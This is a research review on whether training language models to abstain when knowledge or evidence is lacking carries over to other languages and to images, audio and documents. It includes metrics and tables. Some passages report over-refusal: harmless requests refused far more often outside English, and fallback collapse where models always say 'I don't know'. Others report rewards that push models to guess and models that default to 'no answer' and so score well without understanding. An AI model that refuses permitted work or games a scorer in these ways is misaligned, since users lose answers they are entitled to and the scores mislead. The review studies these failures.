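# Whether trained abstention carries over to other languages and to images, audio and documents

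## What abstention training teaches and what counts as transfer

In research on language models, abstention means withholding an answer because the model lacks the knowledge or evidence to give one. It differs from refusing a harmful request, which the model could often answer. Developers can train models to abstain, and most of that training uses English text. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, noted that earlier researchers had evaluated their methods only on English. But people ask these models questions in many languages and attach photographs, recordings and scanned documents.

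*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions for testing abstention, includes one from a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone, a steroid, per kilogram of body weight. She asks how much to give but doesn't say what the dog weighs, so the model can't work out the dose. She could also ask in Telugu, a language of southern India, photograph the dog beside the pill bottle and ask about the picture, or send a recording of the vet's instructions in which nobody mentions the weight. In all four cases, the model should decline to name a dose and ask for the weight. If anything, the photograph makes this harder, because the model could try to guess the dog's weight from it.

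### Reasons to withhold an answer

The missing weight is an example of missing evidence, because the information the owner supplied does not settle the question. A question can also have a false premise. For example, asking in which year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize assumes that she won three, when she won two. No model can answer either kind of question. A knowledge gap is specific to a model, because the question has an answer but that model would get it wrong.

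These cases may well behave differently when the language or the input changes. Translating a question doesn't supply missing evidence, but the model may not read Telugu, or a photograph, well enough to notice that the evidence is missing. Knowledge gaps can differ between languages. A model may know a fact in English but not in Telugu, in which case it should answer the English question and decline the Telugu one. To reject a false premise, the model must know the fact that contradicts it and must also contradict the user. When the question is about a picture, the relevant facts depend on that picture. For example, a question about the colour of a man's hat has a false premise only if the picture shows him bareheaded.

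Training can affect these cases differently even within text. Kirichenko and colleagues compared checkpoints released after each training stage of Tülu 3, a series of open models. Fine-tuning on example answers, and then on human preferences, mostly made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions. But they abstained less often when the question lacked necessary context, with the sharpest drop during fine-tuning on example answers, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. A transfer result for false premises therefore can't show whether abstention on missing evidence transfers too.

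### How models learn to abstain

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely adopted recipe. The original model answers each question once from a set with an answer key. Questions it answers correctly go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. Each training example consists of the question, the answer from the key, a fixed prompt asking whether the model is sure, and the ending "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the answer and the ending, and the loss excludes the words of the question. In use, the model gives its answer, receives the same prompt, and completes it.

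*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses a variant of R-Tuning in which "I don't know" entirely replaces the answer as the training target for questions beyond the model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also tried splitting the questions without using the answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and put the half with the most varied answers into the uncertain set.

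Zhang and colleagues also ran a small transfer experiment within English. They trained on half of the subject areas in two question sets and tested on the other half, scoring the models by average precision, which is high when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. On the familiar subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning for all three model sizes on both sets. On the unfamiliar subjects, it did better in four of six comparisons. With R-Tuning, the largest model scored 13 points higher on one set (77.3 against 64.1), while the middle-sized model scored more than three points lower on the same set. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless call refusal a "meta-skill" that generalises across tasks, relying chiefly on a second experiment in which they trained on five datasets at once and tested on a sixth. That claim is reasonable for tasks, but neither experiment changed the language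 or the type of input.

Other methods change the training signal. Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and shifts it towards the better one. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) builds such pairs, along with ordinary fine-tuning examples, from questions that a particular assistant can or cannot answer correctly. To teach abstention when evidence is missing, *Know the Unknown*, by Li, Tang and Yang, trains models on questions about a supplied text.

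Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a right answer a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and a safe fallback such as "I don't know" an amount *c* in between. A model that would be right with probability *p* gets an average reward of *p* by answering and *c* by abstaining, so it should answer when *p* exceeds *c*. But in a maze task, standard algorithms collapsed into always taking the fallback at every tested value of *c* from 0.3 upwards. One of those algorithms caused the same collapse in a language model trained on mathematics. To prevent this, Arora and colleagues instead maximise (1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log P(no error), which keeps pushing the model away from permanent fallback. Compared with training that rewarded only right answers, this method cut the error rate on problems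 from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 79.1% to 8.9%, and lowered the success rate by 3.1 points.

The choice of reward also determines which reason for abstaining the model learns. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for abstaining when a problem lacks a premise and a penalty of 1 for abstaining on a complete problem. A wrong answer to a complete problem carries no penalty, so a model that cannot solve one does better to guess. Training a model to abstain when information is missing therefore mildly discourages it from abstaining when it lacks knowledge. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) instead reward the model for agreeing with itself, over eight attempts, on whether a task is feasible. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on self-generated tests rose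 from 33.6% to 43.1%. Consistently wrong judgments earn the same reward as consistently correct ones, although scores on an outside test rose as well. The filter also removed tasks that mentioned images or video, where the models could already identify their limits, so the training covered only text.

### Signal, decision, expression

An abstention has three parts. The model needs an internal signal that distinguishes questions it should decline from the rest. The model, or the system around it, has to compare that signal with a cutoff, the confidence level below which it withholds its answer. It then has to express the decision in words that a user or scorer will recognise.

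Experiments on English text show that a model can detect that a question is unanswerable and still fail to abstain. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models unanswerable mathematics problems with a hint prompt, which tells the model that the question may have no answer. The models abstained on between 17% and 54% of the problems. Yet by the end of the reasoning, a probe (a simple classifier that reads one property off a model's internal activations) could in most cases tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. When the models failed to abstain, their confidence in "I don't know" had been lower during the reasoning. These models had no abstention training from the experimenters. Gu and colleagues found that such training narrows the gap between detecting and abstaining but does not close it.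 After reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises, a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters abstained on 63.6% of such problems, up from 21.1%, but its written reasoning acknowledged the missing information in 77.8%.

The signal and the decision can fail separately in a new language or input type. The signal fails if the model processes Telugu too poorly to detect that the weight is missing, or if the image encoder passes on too little of the photograph. The decision fails if the signal still separates right answers from wrong ones but does so on a different scale. Suppose a developer sets the cutoff at 0.7 using English questions, and the model's confidence in its right answers is typically 0.9 in English and 0.6 in Telugu. The model may rank its Telugu answers perfectly by how likely they are to be right and still withhold most of the correct ones. A lower cutoff for Telugu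 would fix this problem but not a missing signal.

Failures of expression are the easiest to mistake for something else. R-Tuning teaches a short string of English words, and a model may remain cautious in Telugu without using that string. Even in text alone, models decline in more than one way. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of models with and without document search, 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions denied the question's premise when models had no search, compared with 13.8% when they had a single search. A scorer that looked only for "I don't know" would miss all of these denials. Kirichenko and colleagues use a language model as judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. Anyone who reuses such a judge in another language has to validate it in that language, or its errors will be mistaken for the tested model's.

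### Measures

The commonest single score is abstain accuracy. Feng and colleagues write it as

(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN),

where TP (true positives) counts wrong answers that the model withheld and TN (true negatives) right answers that it gave. FP counts right answers withheld, which are false abstentions, and FN wrong answers given. On an unanswerable question any substantive answer is wrong, so abstaining always adds to TP.

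Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, (TN + FN) divided by the total. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, FN / (TN + FN). Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the questions their model answered, which is one minus selective risk. The table applies the measures to a hypothetical set of 100 questions, of which a model would get 60 right if it answered them all. It gives false abstention as a share of those 60.

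| Behaviour | Abstain accuracy | False abstention | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.60 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Withholds everything | 0.40 | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| Withholds 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 0.80 | 8% | 70% | 21% |

Abstain accuracy can mislead when comparing languages. If the same model would get only 30 of the 100 right in another language, it would score 0.70 there by abstaining on all of them. Because a model that knows little can get a respectable score this way, abstain accuracy should be reported with coverage or false abstention.

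All of these measures depend on where the cutoff lies, except the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one ranks the answers from most to least confident, takes the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on, and averages those rates. With four answers in the order right, right, wrong, right, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.15. If the wrong answer came last, the AURC would be about 0.06. Lower is better. Because the AURC depends on the ranking and not the cutoff, it comes closest to measuring the signal by itself. If a model's AURC is no worse in Telugu but its false abstentions increase sharply, the problem is the cutoff.

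### What a clean test of transfer needs

To show that abstention training transfers, an experimenter has to train a model in one condition only, such as English text, and test it in another. Zero-shot transfer is performance in a language or input type that the abstention training did not include. It is hard to test with a commercial model, because the maker may already have trained the model to abstain in many languages. Studies that only prompt such a model show how it behaves in Telugu or on photographs, but not whether that behaviour transferred or was trained directly.

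Measuring transfer therefore requires an untrained baseline, which is the same model tested on the same questions before abstention training. A copy with ordinary fine-tuning is also useful, as in the R-Tuning experiments, because any fine-tuning may change how a model answers. The experimenter also needs a model trained in the target condition. Suppose abstain accuracy in the target language is 0.50 without training, 0.62 after English training and 0.70 after training in the language itself. English training has then produced 60% of the gain from training in the target language. Without the 0.70 figure, the experimenter can't tell poor transfer from a condition in which abstention is hard to learn at all. For knowledge gaps, the experimenter must also redo the labels in the target language, because what the model would get wrong in English poorly predicts what it would get wrong in Telugu.

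A test of transfer has to include answerable questions. Zhang and colleagues tried R-Tuning on three sets of unanswerable questions, many with false premises or invented concepts. Their models refused between 87% and 99% of the questions, while models without R-Tuning refused at most 35%. This is an impressive step from abstaining because of knowledge gaps to abstaining for another reason. But the comparison included no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

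### Abstention in text from 2025 to 2026

Abstention can transfer only if a model already abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tested 20 models. Abstention ranged from near-perfect on a set of famous unknowns to almost none on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average for the two models the study compared with their predecessors, and abstention worsened even in mathematics and science. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped.

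Those models are now old. In October 2026, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Every question included an explicit option to abstain and appeared twice, once with the right answer among the choices and once with a wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for one ChatGPT model to 63% for Astra. Replacing it with a wrong answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

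Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first condition as false, which seems too strict. A model that does not know an obscure finding about the Arctic is right to abstain, and Astra, which abstained most often, also had the highest abstain accuracy (0.54) and the most reliable answers when it did respond. Removing the right answer may have had little effect because the models did not know the subject, since a model that cannot identify the right answer is unlikely to notice its absence. The figures do show that current models differ enormously in how readily they abstain, so a raw abstention rate in another language is almost impossible to interpret without the same model's English rate.

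Targeted training can do much better on text. Gu and colleagues taught models to write whether a problem is answerable before solving it, and to stop there if it is not. They tested the trained models on problems with missing premises and on four parts of AbstentionBench, one of them medical. When the models noticed that information was missing, they nearly always abstained.

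## Models trained on English unanswerable questions and tested in other languages

In *Cross-Lingual Extractive Question Answering with Unanswerable Questions*, Gorodissky, Sulem and Roth (2025) tested whether abstention on missing evidence carries over between languages. They trained models only on English questions about English passages, including questions the passage did not answer, then tested them with either the question or the passage in another language. The best model kept most of what it had learned. Several others only appear to have done so, because a model that can't read Thai can still score perfectly on unanswerable questions about Thai passages by always replying "no answer".

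### How the test works

In extractive question answering, a model gets a question and a passage, and must either copy the answer from the passage or report that the passage doesn't contain one. The training data came from SQuAD 2.0, an English collection of answerable and unanswerable questions about Wikipedia passages.

The test score is F1, which ranges from 0 to 100. On answerable questions, it measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, and abstaining scores zero. On unanswerable questions, it is the percentage the model declined to answer.

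The first test set, miXQuAD, covers 12 languages including English. Gorodissky and colleagues combined 1,190 answerable questions from XQuAD, an existing set of translated questions and passages, with 882 unanswerable questions about the same passages from SQuAD 2.0. None of the unanswerable questions were in the training data. They then tested two settings. In the "English questions" setting, the question is in English and the passage is in another language, such as Hindi. In the "English contexts" setting, the languages are swapped.

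For the second setting, the researchers translated the unanswerable questions with Google Translate, then translated each one back into English and measured how close in meaning it was to the original. They kept only questions with a similarity above 0.75, which left roughly 600 of the 882 in Thai and about 700 in Arabic and Chinese.

The second test set, MLQA-IDK, covers seven languages and extends the existing MLQA collection. The researchers made questions unanswerable by swapping a name or replacing a word with its opposite. For example, one passage lists several makers of growth hormone, and an altered question asks who made the *last* version that the American drug regulator approved. The passage doesn't contain the answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 altered questions and found 7% faulty. The models were trained on SQuAD 2.0, so this test set differs from their training data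 in the source of its questions as well as in language.

The researchers fine-tuned six models and prompted six, with two models in both groups. The prompts included three worked examples in English, one of them unanswerable. The prompted scores can serve as an untrained baseline, though an imperfect one, because even the plain prompt includes an example of abstention.

These tests measure whether a model abstains when the passage doesn't contain the answer, and provide little evidence about how it handles gaps in its own knowledge. Aya-101, an open multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, relied on the passage for its answers. Its score on answerable questions fell from 73.2 to 2.6 when the researchers removed the passage.

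### What English training did for Aya-101

With a plain prompt, Aya-101 scored 67.9 on answerable English questions and 35.2 on unanswerable ones. A hint prompt raised the unanswerable score to 54.7 and left the answerable score almost unchanged at 66.7. Fine-tuning on English raised the answerable score to 77.1 and the unanswerable score to 86.8.

These averages include English, which raises them slightly. In the other 11 languages, fine-tuning raised the average unanswerable score from 33.0 to 86.2, compared with a rise from 59.2 to 93.4 in English. After training, the model declined 84% to 88% of the unanswerable questions in each of the 11, five to nine points below its English rate. Its answerable score outside English also rose by ten points, so it didn't achieve this by declining everything.

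Without any training, the hint closed about 20 points of the 52-point gap between the plain prompt and the fine-tuned model. For GPT-4o mini, a commercial model that the researchers could only prompt, it raised the unanswerable score from 5.0 to 60.2. Asking models to translate the question first gave no further benefit on average, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's answerable score from 49.6 to 31.0.

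Fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 teaches the question-answering task as well as abstention. On answerable questions, the prompted Aya-101 scored only 24.7 with Thai passages and 20.6 with Hindi passages. After fine-tuning on English alone, it scored 78.4 and 79.3 respectively. English data can't have taught it Thai, so it must have been able to read Thai already. Before fine-tuning, it may have been replying in English, the language of the question, when the scoring required words copied from the passage. Some of the gain on unanswerable questions may likewise come from learning the task rather than learning to abstain. A copy of Aya-101 fine-tuned only on answerable questions would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include one.

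### The default to "no answer"

Aya-23, a related model with 8 billion parameters, gained much less from the same English data. Its score on unanswerable questions rose from 16.8 to 59.0, while its score on answerable questions fell from 59.0 to 50.7. After fine-tuning, mBERT, a small and much older multilingual model, scored 86.1 on unanswerable questions, within a point of Aya-101, but 34.1 on answerable ones.

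mBERT and two similar models score high on unanswerable questions but low on answerable ones, which suggests that they often choose "no answer" because they understand the passage poorly. Gorodissky and colleagues instead take the high unanswerable scores as a sign that such models excel at recognising when a passage holds no answer. Models of this kind usually score every stretch of the passage as a possible answer, with "no answer" as one more option. English training has taught them to choose "no answer" when no stretch matches the question well. In a language they read poorly, this can happen even when the passage contains the answer, so they decline many answerable questions along with the unanswerable ones.

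The published scores don't include how often each fine-tuned model declined answerable questions, but they do put an upper limit on that rate. Abstaining on an answerable question scores zero, so a model with an answerable score of 77 can have declined at most 23% of those questions. If it declined 87% of the unanswerable ones, its two abstention rates differ by at least 64 points. A large difference means the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. The table gives this minimum difference for several models with English questions, averaged over the 12 languages.

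| Model and method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Minimum difference in abstention rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101, plain prompt | 67.9 | 35.2 | 3 |
| Aya-101, hint prompt | 66.7 | 54.7 | 21 |
| Aya-101, fine-tuned | 77.1 | 86.8 | 64 |
| Aya-23, fine-tuned | 50.7 | 59.0 | 10 |
| mT5-large, fine-tuned | 50.6 | 82.2 | 33 |
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 34.1 | 86.1 | 20 |
| A model that always says "no answer" | 0 | 100 | 0 |

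The true differences could be larger, since some low scores on answerable questions come from wrong answers rather than abstentions. But Aya-101 is the only model whose scores alone show that it distinguishes strongly between answerable and unanswerable questions. mBERT may have responded "no answer" to up to two thirds of the answerable questions.

The problem isn't visible in the study's overall average either. Unanswerable questions make up 43% of miXQuAD in the English-questions setting, so a model that always declines would average 42.6. Five of the six prompted models scored below that with the plain prompt.

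### Thai, Hindi and the side that is in English

The default is clearer in the scores for single languages. The next table gives three fine-tuned models' scores on answerable questions, then on unanswerable ones. The questions are in English and the passages are in the language named.

| Passage language | Aya-101 | Aya-23 | mT5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.8 / 93.4 | 77.1 / 81.3 | 82.9 / 86.0 |
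| Spanish | 81.2 / 88.1 | 67.7 / 38.7 | 66.3 / 81.4 |
| Arabic | 73.1 / 85.6 | 52.7 / 46.0 | 30.2 / 83.0 |
| Russian | 72.6 / 87.3 | 56.8 / 43.9 | 35.3 / 86.2 |
| Chinese | 71.7 / 86.9 | 36.9 / 61.5 | 41.3 / 81.5 |
| Hindi | 79.3 / 85.5 | 6.8 / 76.1 | 38.0 / 84.4 |
| Thai | 78.4 / 85.4 | 4.1 / 93.1 | 43.9 / 80.1 |

After training in English, Aya-23 scored 93.1 on unanswerable questions in Thai, higher than in any other language, including English. It also answered almost no Thai questions correctly, so the score is what one would expect from a model that declines nearly every question about a Thai passage. Without Thai and Hindi, Aya-23's overall average drops from 59.0 to 54.

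The scores for mT5-large, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, are harder to interpret. Its score on unanswerable questions barely changes across languages, while its score on answerable questions ranges from 30 to 83. If the model could really tell which passages lack an answer, it should do so less accurately in languages it reads less well. The steady score suggests that the model makes up for what it fails to understand by answering "unanswerable" by default.

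Swapping the languages of the passage and question helps test whether a model is defaulting to "unanswerable". When the passage is in English and only the question is in another language, the model can read the longer text and has less reason to default. With this swap, mT5-large's average answerable score rises from 50.6 to 71.0, and its unanswerable score falls from 82.2 to 74.2. For Aya-23 with Thai questions, the answerable score rises from 4.1 to 44.4, and the unanswerable score falls from 93.1 to 42.3. The translation filter means the two settings don't use exactly the same unanswerable questions, but that is unlikely to explain a 50-point drop. Fine-tuned Aya-101 hardly changes, with averages of 78.4 and 84.4.

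The default also appears without any fine-tuning. BLOOMZ, another open multilingual model, declined 96% of the unanswerable Thai questions about English passages when given a hint prompt, and it scored 1.3 on the answerable ones.

Averaged over all models and methods, scores for Thai fall from 47.6 with English passages to 31.9 with Thai ones, and scores for Hindi fall from 51.8 to 29.0. For Spanish and German, the language of the passage makes almost no difference. Gorodissky and colleagues suggest that questions have a simpler structure than passages, and that a model trained on English can copy an answer more easily from English text. When they grouped the languages by score, Hindi was grouped with Chinese and Thai, well away from Spanish and German, to which it is distantly related. The researchers point to non-Latin scripts as the common factor, but Russian, Arabic and Greek also have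 non-Latin scripts and fell into other groups.

On MLQA-IDK, with English questions, fine-tuned Aya-101 scored 62.1 on answerable and 81.0 on unanswerable items, up from 57.5 and 37.1 with a plain prompt. The benefit of training therefore carried over, with some loss, when the data and language both changed. The warning sign from miXQuAD reappeared only on Chinese passages, where the model had its highest unanswerable score (84.0) and its lowest answerable score (40.8).

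### Low-resource languages

Most of the 12 languages in miXQuAD have plenty of text online. Low-resource languages appear only in a further test on XTREME-UP, which pairs English passages with questions in Arabic, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Russian and 26 Indic languages. Feng and colleagues found that prompted models abstain less reliably in low-resource languages.

Fine-tuning on English made Aya-101 worse overall on the Indic questions. Its score on unanswerable questions rose from 85.5 to 88.5, but its score on answerable ones fell from 62.0 to 45.5. Only about 15% of the questions are unanswerable, so the average fell by 13 points. In their discussion, Gorodissky and colleagues mention the gain but not the larger loss, which appears in their appendix. The answerable score also fell by 11 points for Arabic and 14 for Russian, so the loss isn't confined to low-resource languages.

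With a plain prompt, Aya-101 declined 85.5% of the unanswerable Indic questions, against 35.2% in miXQuAD, so the Indic questions were probably easier to recognise as unanswerable. English training therefore had little room to improve abstention and could still do harm. If the lost answers became abstentions, the training made the model too cautious in these languages, but the scores don't separate abstentions from wrong answers. The study also doesn't break the Indic average down by language, so very poor results in one or two languages could have lowered it considerably.

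### What happened to the model's confidence

Moving the cutoff for a language helps only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Gorodissky and colleagues estimated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, on a scale where lower numbers mean more confidence.

With a plain prompt, Aya-101's right answers averaged −0.900 and its wrong answers −0.829, meaning it was modestly more confident when it was right. After fine-tuning, the averages were −0.865 and −0.875, so the gap had closed and the model was very slightly more confident when it was wrong. The hint prompt instead widened the gap a little.

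English fine-tuning thus trained the model to abstain in its output, but weakened the confidence signal that a developer could have used to adjust when it abstains. If the fine-tuned model is too cautious on questions in Bengali, moving a cutoff on this kind of confidence won't help. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one fine-tuned model and one measure of confidence, and a difference between two averages is a weaker measure of how well confidence ranks the answers than an AURC would be. A probe on the model's activations might still find a usable signal.

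### What remains untested

In both main test sets and in XTREME-UP, either the question or the passage is in English. None of these results covers the obvious case in practice, where someone asks a question in Hindi about a Hindi document. That could well be harder, since Aya-101 always had either the question or the passage in the language it was trained on.

Machine translation causes a separate problem in the English-contexts setting. The filter removes questions that translate badly, so the remaining ones are cleaner than what people actually type. It also can't catch every error, because a mistranslated question may still translate back into good English.

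There is also no model trained on unanswerable questions in Thai or Hindi for comparison, so we don't know how much of the possible gain English training delivered. The English scores are the closest substitute, and fine-tuned Aya-101 did well by that standard. However, it is only one model, from an older generation.

### Training a model to report what it knows

When the model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it has to judge what it knows rather than what a passage contains. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models on TriviaQA, a set of English general-knowledge questions. They put each question to the model in two separate conversations, asking for the answer in one and asking whether it knew the answer, "yes" or "no", in the other. The model earned one point for a right answer and one for a "yes" or "no" that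 matched whether it had answered correctly.

The training method, ESMA, doesn't use the usual gradient calculations. It makes 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy on 256 questions, and shifts the original weights towards the copies that did best. It repeats this process 750 times. The method allows a single reward to depend on what the model does in two separate conversations.

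Park and colleagues measure the result with a statistic from psychology, *d*′. They take the share of correctly answered questions to which the model said "yes" (the hit rate) and the share of wrongly answered questions to which it also said "yes" (the false alarm rate). Then

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the model says "yes" equally often in both cases, *d*′ is zero. With a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 31% it is about 1, which the researchers call moderate. A model can't raise *d*′ simply by saying "no" to everything, so the measure guards against the default that troubles the passage tests.

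They then tested two of the trained models, without further training, in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The questions came from MKQA, a multilingual set drawn from the same source as NQ Open, an English set they also used for testing. The instructions and the words for "yes" and "no" were in the language being tested. The table shows *d*′ before and after the English training.

| Test | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
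|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (English) | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| NQ Open (English) | 0.19 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.84 |
| MKQA, Chinese | 0.08 → 0.29 | 0.50 → 0.56 |
| MKQA, Korean | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.26 → 0.38 |
| MKQA, Spanish | 0.49 → 0.63 | 0.44 → 0.72 |

Both models improved in all three other languages, but by less than on NQ Open, which changes the questions but not the language. The smaller model gained 0.60 on NQ Open and between 0.14 and 0.21 in the other languages, or roughly a quarter to a third as much. Park and colleagues call its gains in those languages "substantial", which is generous. The larger model's gains ranged from about an eighth of its NQ Open gain, in Chinese, to just over half, in Spanish.

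The models also answered very few questions correctly in these languages. After training, the smaller one answered 5.9% of the Chinese questions correctly and 2.0% of the Korean ones, so its hit rate in Korean is based on very few questions.

Because accuracy was low, the correct self-report was almost always "no", meaning that the model did not know the answer. In Chinese, the smaller model's self-report matched its performance on only 8.4% of the questions after training, down from 13.1%, so it reported knowing the answer to at least 91% of the Chinese questions that it got wrong. Training slightly improved the model's ranking of Chinese questions but left the cutoff between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. In Spanish, the match rate rose from 23.9% to 38.8%.

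None of this involved withholding an answer. In English, the researchers added an instruction, absent from the training, to say "I don't know" when unsure. The 3-billion-parameter model's choice between answering and abstaining then matched its knowledge in 78.1% of cases, up from 59.9%. They report no such test in the other languages.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for measuring abstention. Park and colleagues also applied R-Tuning to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in English. Average precision, the score R-Tuning is meant to improve, rose from 14.7% to 92.8%, while *d*′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. Because the two scores can move in opposite directions even in English, the small gains in Chinese and Korean can't be taken as gains in abstention.

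### Reasoning and safety refusal

Two larger studies from 2026 tested how other trained behaviours carry over between languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models to solve reasoning puzzles with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They ran the training separately in 11 languages and tested every resulting model in all 11. This let them compare English training with training in the target language, which the abstention studies did not do. On the kinds of puzzle used in training, English training raised German scores by 22.9 points and German training raised them by 26.4, so English training produced 87% of the gain from training in German. The equivalent share was 61% for Telugu and 54% for Swahili.

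Reasoning trained in English can carry over well to other languages, though least well to those with little text. A model earns nothing by giving the same reply to every puzzle, so a gain in reasoning is much easier to trust than a gain in abstention, which could come from declining by default. The training rewarded only correct answers, which encourages guessing, and that tendency could spread between languages along with the reasoning. Dobler and colleagues also report that training in some languages caused severe losses in others on tasks outside the training set, in combinations of model and language that could not have been predicted from the averages.

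Refusing harmful requests looks closer to abstention, since in both cases the model declines. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained several open models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, then tested them in 16 languages that the safety data didn't include. The success rate of attacks in those languages differed from the rate in the training languages by at most 1.2 points.

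However, the safety data covered 44 languages, so the result shows that broad multilingual training carries over to a few more languages, not what English training alone would do. A model also needs only the gist of a harmful request to refuse it, and a request for help with a bomb is as harmful in Swahili as in English. But to abstain correctly, the model has to compare the details of a question with a passage, or with whatever it knows in that language.

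Neuwinger and colleagues also measured false abstention, or how often models refused harmless requests worded like harmful ones. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the first stage of training left that rate unchanged in English, at 10.3%, but raised the average in the other languages from 2.7% to 28.4%. Testing only in English would have missed this increase. A second stage brought the average down only to 19.8%. Human raters agreed with just 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable.

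## How large the gaps between languages are

Most studies of abstention in other languages prompt or measure finished models, so they show how large the gaps between languages are but not whether English training narrowed them. Feng and colleagues made the first broad comparison by testing nine existing abstention methods in languages other than English. In one model, abstain accuracy was on average 8.4 percentage points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Part of that gap may only reflect differences in how many questions the model answers correctly in each language.

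### Nine methods outside English

The questions came from machine translations of two English test sets. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and HellaSwag contains questions that require choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. Feng and colleagues compared eight high-resource languages (Russian, German, Chinese, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Vietnamese) with seven low-resource ones (Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada), with about 800 test questions in each. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Aya-13B, also called Aya-101, the model that later learned from English passages to abstain so well. All three models are now old, so the figures don't show how current models perform.

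One of the nine methods uses instruction tuning. The other eight leave the model unchanged. For example, some read its output probabilities, and others ask it to state a confidence or judge its own answer. The table gives the average abstain accuracy of four methods on MMLU in the high-resource and low-resource languages.

| Method | Aya-13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model states a confidence | 0.613 → 0.486 | 0.432 → 0.487 |
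| Instruction tuning | 0.539 → 0.404 | 0.789 → 0.473 |
| The model judges its own answer | 0.410 → 0.337 | 0.686 → 0.589 |
| "Conflict", a consistency check | 0.564 → 0.564 | 0.730 → 0.589 |

Stated confidence was Aya-13B's best method in the high-resource languages, where the model gave meaningful numbers between 0 and 1. In the low-resource languages it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so any cutoff would withhold nearly all of its answers or nearly none. Aya-13B's largest drop from high-resource to low-resource languages was 20.5 points, from 0.615 to 0.410, on HellaSwag with the method that asks the model whether it needs more information. GPT-4 dropped even more with instruction tuning, by 31.6 points on MMLU.

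The gap varies with the method and the model. In the low-resource languages, the consistency check scored 14 points lower with GPT-4 but no lower with Aya-13B, while GPT-4's stated confidence scored slightly higher.

All seven low-resource languages are South Asian, so these results are weak evidence about Swahili, Yoruba or Icelandic. They also share some disadvantages that have little to do with abstention. They use non-Latin scripts, which models tend to split into many small pieces, and translation software may handle them less well than French or German. Averaged over models, datasets and methods, abstain accuracy was 0.484 in Tamil and 0.492 in Malayalam, compared with 0.520 across all seven.

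The gaps were widest in subjects such as US history, European history and US foreign policy, and narrowest in subjects such as physics and electrical engineering. Feng and colleagues conclude that culture drives abstention, but the pattern would look much the same if the models knew less about American history in Kannada.

### Reusing a decision made in English

A developer could avoid weak abstention in Telugu by translating each question into English, deciding from the English version whether to abstain, and applying that decision to the Telugu answer. When the reason to abstain is missing knowledge, this works only if the model should abstain on the same questions in both languages.

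Feng and colleagues tested whether decisions to abstain carry over between languages by using parallel questions in groups of three languages. They counted an overlap when their method, which uses the model's feedback in several languages, withheld an answer in at least two of the three. The overlap was 74.5% for three related languages and 48.1% for three unrelated ones. It was 70.5% for three high-resource languages and 48.4% for three low-resource ones. They conclude that decisions carry over only partly, and mainly between related or high-resource languages.

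These counts are weak evidence, because overlap rises whenever a method abstains more. A method that abstained at random on two thirds of the questions in each language would abstain in at least two of the three languages on 74% of them. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues instead count full agreement, where the method abstains in all three languages or in none. The related languages agreed on 23.1% of the questions and the unrelated ones on 20.9%, so relatedness hardly matters. The high-resource group agreed on 32.1% and the low-resource group on 16.2%. Only the high-resource group exceeded the 25% expected from a method that abstains at random half the time in each language.

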